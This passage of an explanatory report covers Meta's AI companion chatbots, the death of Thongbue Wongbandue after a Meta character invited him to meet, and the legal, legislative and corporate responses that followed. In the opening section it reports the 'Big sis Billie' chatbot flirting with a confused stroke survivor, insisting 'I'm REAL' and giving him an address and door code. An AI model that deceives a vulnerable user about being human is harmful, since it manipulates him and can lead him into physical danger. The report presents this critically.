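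On 25 March 2025 he packed a suitcase to visit a friend in New York and would not say who it was. His family spent the day trying to stop him. They distracted him with errands, hid his phone and called the police, who could only persuade him to carry a tracking device. That evening he hurried off to catch a train, fell near a parking lot in New Brunswick and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March. When his family looked through his phone, they discovered that the friend was "Big sis Billie", the character Meta had kept on Messenger after dropping Kendall Jenner's version.

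The family gave Reuters the whole chat, which is about a thousand words long. It began when Wongbandue typed the letter T, apparently by accident. He addressed the chatbot as his sister and told it he had had a stroke and was confused. Although he never asked for romance, the chatbot flirted with him and then said it had feelings for him "beyond just sisterly love".

Several design features made it easy for him to believe that he was writing to a woman. The chat opened with a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The only lasting sign that the woman wasn't real was the label "AI" in small type under the name. A blue check mark stayed beside the profile picture throughout. Meta uses the mark to show that a profile is authentic. This profile was authentic in the sense that Meta had made the character, but someone who sees the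 mark beside a woman's face is likely to conclude that she exists. The chat also sat in the same inbox as his conversations with family and friends.

The meeting was partly his idea. Early on he had told the chatbot that it should visit him, and when it said it had feelings for him, he answered that they should meet first. The chatbot then offered to come that weekend, and when he suggested visiting instead, it described an apartment nearby with the door unlocked. He asked several times whether it was real. The chatbot answered "I'm REAL", and when he asked where it lived, it gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

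The chatbot's claim to be real did the most damage, because it overrode every other clue. Someone who misses a label can still ask whether a chatbot is real, as Wongbandue did. His daughter, Julie, thought he would probably have stayed home if the chatbot had not said it was. Nothing in the Content Risk Standards prohibited the claim or the invitation. Meta declined to explain why it allows chatbots to tell users they are real people, and said only that Big sis Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be" her.

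One death cannot show how often Meta's chatbots mislead people, or how many of those people come to harm. It is also unclear how far the chatbot was responsible for this death. It gave the man a reason to travel, but he died from a fall, and Horwitz himself told Hendrix that "a lot of bad luck" was involved. His wife first suspected a human swindler, who might have fooled him too. The case is also weak evidence about healthy adults, most of whom would have noticed that "123 Main Street" sounds made up.

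It does show that a character designed by Meta could, without a user scripting it, tell a confused man that it was a person waiting for him. Big sis Billie did something similar four months after the man died, when it invited Horwitz on a date at a real rooftop bar near Penn Station in Manhattan.

Wongbandue's family did not condemn all AI companions. Linda said a chatbot that helped someone out of a slump would be fine, but she questioned why Meta had made flirtation so central. Julie did not mind that Billie told her father what he wanted to hear, and asked only why it had to lie. The comfort does not seem to depend on the lie, since a chatbot also helped people in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment who knew they were talking to a chatbot.

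## The political and legal response, and what Meta changed

Officials responded to these reports mostly by trying to protect children, and little of what they have demanded or won would have helped a confused 76-year-old man. Their clearest victory is a New Mexico court's ban on romantic chatbot conversations with minors. Meta went further in January 2026, announcing that it would block teenagers from using its AI characters, but it did so voluntarily and called the measure a pause.

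### Letters and inquiries

Two groups of officials wrote to Meta months before Reuters published the Content Risk Standards. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote on 29 April 2025, three days after The Wall Street Journal described its test conversations. Blackburn and Blumenthal (2025) told Zuckerberg to immediately withdraw any chatbot that could hold a sexual or romantic conversation with a minor. They also asked for records of how Meta had made its decisions, including internal communications, by 13 May.

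Four weeks later, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and counterparts in 27 other states sent Meta six questions, with answers due by 10 June. They emphasized that adults could practice grooming children on characters that posed as minors, a danger the senators had only touched on. They asked whether Meta would end romantic role-play for users under 18, and with characters under 18 for users of any age. They did not ask Meta to end such role-play between adults and adult characters.

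Both letters were requests that Meta could legally ignore, and the standards went on permitting romantic conversations with children until August.

Officials moved faster after the Reuters article. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, opened an investigation the next day, 15 August. He gave Meta until 19 September to produce every version of the standards, a list of the products they covered and the names of the people responsible. In September his subcommittee heard from parents whose children had harmed themselves or died after long conversations with Character.AI and ChatGPT, rather than Meta's chatbots. The main public result has been the GUARD Act, a bill Hawley introduced with Blumenthal in October.

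Texas attorney general Ken Paxton took up a different complaint on 18 August, when his office began investigating whether Meta AI Studio and Character.AI mislead people into thinking chatbots are mental health tools (Capriel, *Texas Investigates Meta Over AI Mental Health Services*, 2025). Texas reached a large settlement with Meta over social media a year later, but it is unclear whether that also ended this inquiry.

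In a joint letter on 25 August, 44 attorneys general warned the AI industry that they would hold companies accountable for products that harm children. Particle.news' *44 Attorneys General Warn AI Companies Over Child Safety Failures* names 13 recipients, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the attorneys general singled out Meta. They threatened future lawsuits but did not ask the companies to answer any questions.

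Edward Markey, a Democratic senator, made the broadest demand. On 8 September, Markey (2025) urged Meta to keep everyone under 18 away from all its chatbots, including the Meta AI assistant, until it could show that they did not endanger children's privacy and safety. He had made the same request on 27 September 2023, the day Meta introduced its first characters. By his account, Meta disregarded it and never said whether it had studied the social and emotional effects of chatbots on young people. Meta confirmed, however, that it trained its models on teenagers' conversations. This especially worried Markey because Zuckerberg had suggested that people without a therapist would have an AI, and no real therapist would use a client's confidences that way. Meta has since restricted how its chatbots interact with teenagers, but it still lets teenagers use Meta AI.

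On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The orders are part of a study, and such studies can take years. The commission began an earlier one, on how social media companies use personal data, in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

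### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, so it almost certainly applies to Meta's AI characters. Operators must clearly tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed when an operator breaks the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

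SB 243 still permits much of what the Content Risk Standards allowed. A chatbot with a clear AI label can tell a 14-year-old that it loves them without obviously breaking any of these rules. The disclosure rule protects adults too, but Meta showed Wongbandue a notice and a small label, and the chatbot contradicted both. In a similar case in California, a court would have to decide whether a notice is clear when the chatbot contradicts it.

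Meta's conduct had at most a limited influence on this law. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, before the Journal's article, and its supporters mainly cited the suicides of teenagers who had used other companies' chatbots. The leaked standards came out shortly before the final votes and may have helped the bill pass. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he feared it could end up keeping minors from using such chatbots at all.

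As introduced, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors nationwide and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. It would also make it a crime to offer chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors. The reports about Meta contributed more directly to this bill, since Hawley was already investigating the company, but parents' testimony about its competitors also contributed. Congress had not passed such a ban by late August 2026, when New Mexico's attorney general, Torrez, was still urging it to make his state's protections national law.

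Robert Mahari, a legal scholar and computer scientist who studies AI companions, worries that age limits leave vulnerable adults unprotected. Wongbandue's death supports his concern, because an age check would not have kept a retired chef from Big sis Billie. The GUARD Act partly addresses this problem because it includes a rule that chatbots must not claim to be human, whatever the user's age. That claim was the lie that did the most damage in Wongbandue's case. The rule would do less for an adult who knows that a companion is a program and depends on it anyway.

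Age limits also burden adults, who have to prove their age. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the age checks in Meta's 2026 settlement "invasive" and a risk to everyone's privacy and free expression. *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) quotes her and notes that some children have fooled age-estimation software by drawing on facial hair. Both problems would be at least as serious under the GUARD Act.

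A ban could also fail in court. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) includes the criticism that some of the settlement's restrictions would violate the First Amendment if a statute imposed them. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do.

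### The New Mexico judgment

In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found Meta liable for 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. Chatbots had become part of the case late. Meta tried and failed to withhold its records on them, then asked the judge to exclude testimony about them. The verdict was mainly about children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, so the $375 million does not measure the harm that chatbots did.

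Chatbots mattered more in the second stage of the case. In August the judge ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal category for harms, such as air pollution, that affect a whole community, and ordered it to pay another $567 million. According to Torrez, the state also won a ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors, which is close to what Blackburn and Blumenthal had demanded 16 months earlier. The ban covers only one small state. Gioino reports that in April Meta had threatened to withdraw its apps from New Mexico rather than comply with the court.

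### The multistate settlement

On 26 August 2026, eight days after the trial began, Meta settled a federal lawsuit by other states, which accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to make children use them compulsively and of misleading the public about the risks. The judge approved the settlement the same day, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) added up the payments in the exhibits to Meta's settlement and found a maximum of $17.2 billion over ten years. Of that, $12.2 billion is guaranteed, and the rest depends on whether rival platforms accept similar limits and payments. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) also puts the maximum at about $17 billion.

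Meta (2026) told investors that it would pay about $18 billion and that 52 attorneys general had joined. Its list includes Texas, which was not part of the case and settled separately for more than $1 billion (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Without Texas there are 51, which matches California's announcement and Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). They represent 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026). The Texas settlement probably also explains most of the difference between $17 billion and $18 billion.

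The settlement gives teenagers a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, blocks them from both apps between midnight and 6 a.m., and hides the number of likes. The terms that Meta and the states announced don't restrict what an AI character can write to a teenager. Torrez called the settlement historic but criticized it for this omission.

It may still affect chatbots through its rules on age. Meta's protections for teens work only if Meta knows who is a teen. Within a year, Meta must start checking the ages of its users in the participating states. If it uses a commercial method, it may mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and no more than 10% of those aged 16 and 17. The limits for methods Meta builds itself are looser at first. If Meta has not assessed a new user's age within 14 days, it must treat them as a teen. These rules are stricter than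 trusting a birthday the user typed in, but a tenth of older teenagers could still get an adult's access to AI characters.

The time limits may have less effect, because messaging is exempt from them. Meta said the exemption lets teenagers stay in touch with friends and family. If a chat with Meta AI counts as messaging, a teenager locked out of Instagram at midnight could keep talking to the assistant, and might be more inclined to with the rest of the app blocked.

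States may still sue over chatbots. The agreement preserves claims from certain investigations into Meta's products. Colorado's attorney general identified those investigations in a letter that is not attached to the agreement. On the day of the settlement, he called AI chatbots "a comparable concern" to social media (Whitford and Miller, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, 2026). Torrez had already begun drafting a state law on chatbots. Private lawsuits over social media's effects on young people also continue (Ortutay and Huamani, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, 2026).

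### Meta's safeguards since August 2025

Meta announced its first new limits on 29 August 2025, two weeks after the Reuters article. It said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers, and to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. It also restricted teenagers to a selection of AI characters meant for education and creativity. Meta described these steps as temporary while it worked on more lasting ones.

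In October Meta announced parental controls for early 2026. Parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see the general topics of their teenager's conversations. The off switch was much like the one staff had wanted in 2024. It would not apply to Meta AI, which the company wanted to keep available to teenagers with age-appropriate protections.

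Meta changed course before releasing these controls. On 23 January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, it said it would block teenagers from its AI characters, starting in the coming weeks, until a new version was ready. The pause applied to accounts with a teenager's birthday and to people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software classified as teenagers. It went well beyond the New Mexico ban because it blocked harmless conversations with the characters as well as romantic ones. Teenagers could still use Meta AI, so the pause met only part of Markey's demand.

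Meta promised that the new characters would come with parental controls. There is no clear sign that it has released these characters, and its decision in August 2026 to stop people from making or editing characters suggests that characters are not a priority.

Meta's later safeguards apply to its assistant, Meta AI. The assistant already directed teenagers who mentioned suicide or self-harm to crisis helplines and encouraged them to talk to a trusted adult. Since July 2026, Meta has also alerted parents when a chat suggests their child may be at risk. *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and that Meta would rather send too many than too few. *Meta AI will bring parents into the loop when teens mention self-harm* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that people also review some sensitive conversations.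 *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (ABC News, 2026) mentions new features for emergencies.

In October 2026 Meta added parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app. Parents can see the topics their children have asked about but not the conversations themselves, as Hutchinson reported in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). They can also restrict what their children do in the app, and the tools are available worldwide, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026).

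Showing parents the topics is a reasonable compromise between their worry and a teenager's privacy, though a parent who sees "relationships" on the list will not know whether the child wanted relationship advice or a romantic companion. The greater weakness is that the alerts reach only parents who have set up supervision. Teenagers who have inattentive parents or hidden accounts do not benefit from the alerts, and may need them more than most. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, said the multistate settlement focused too much on giving parents tools rather than restricting harmful features. The same criticism applies to the alerts and topic lists, but not to the pause on AI characters, which protects teenagers even if their parents do nothing.

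Adults have lost much less. They can still talk to existing characters, and none of these safeguards changes Meta's policy of allowing romantic role-play with adults.

Most of the evidence that these safeguards work comes from Meta's own descriptions of them. Under the multistate settlement, an independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, but the announced terms contain no rules on chatbot conversations. Outside testers could repeat the Journal's experiment with accounts registered to 13-year-olds and with accounts on which a 13-year-old has claimed to be an adult. The second test would be harder for Meta to pass because its first protections in 2025 depended largely on the age listed on the account.
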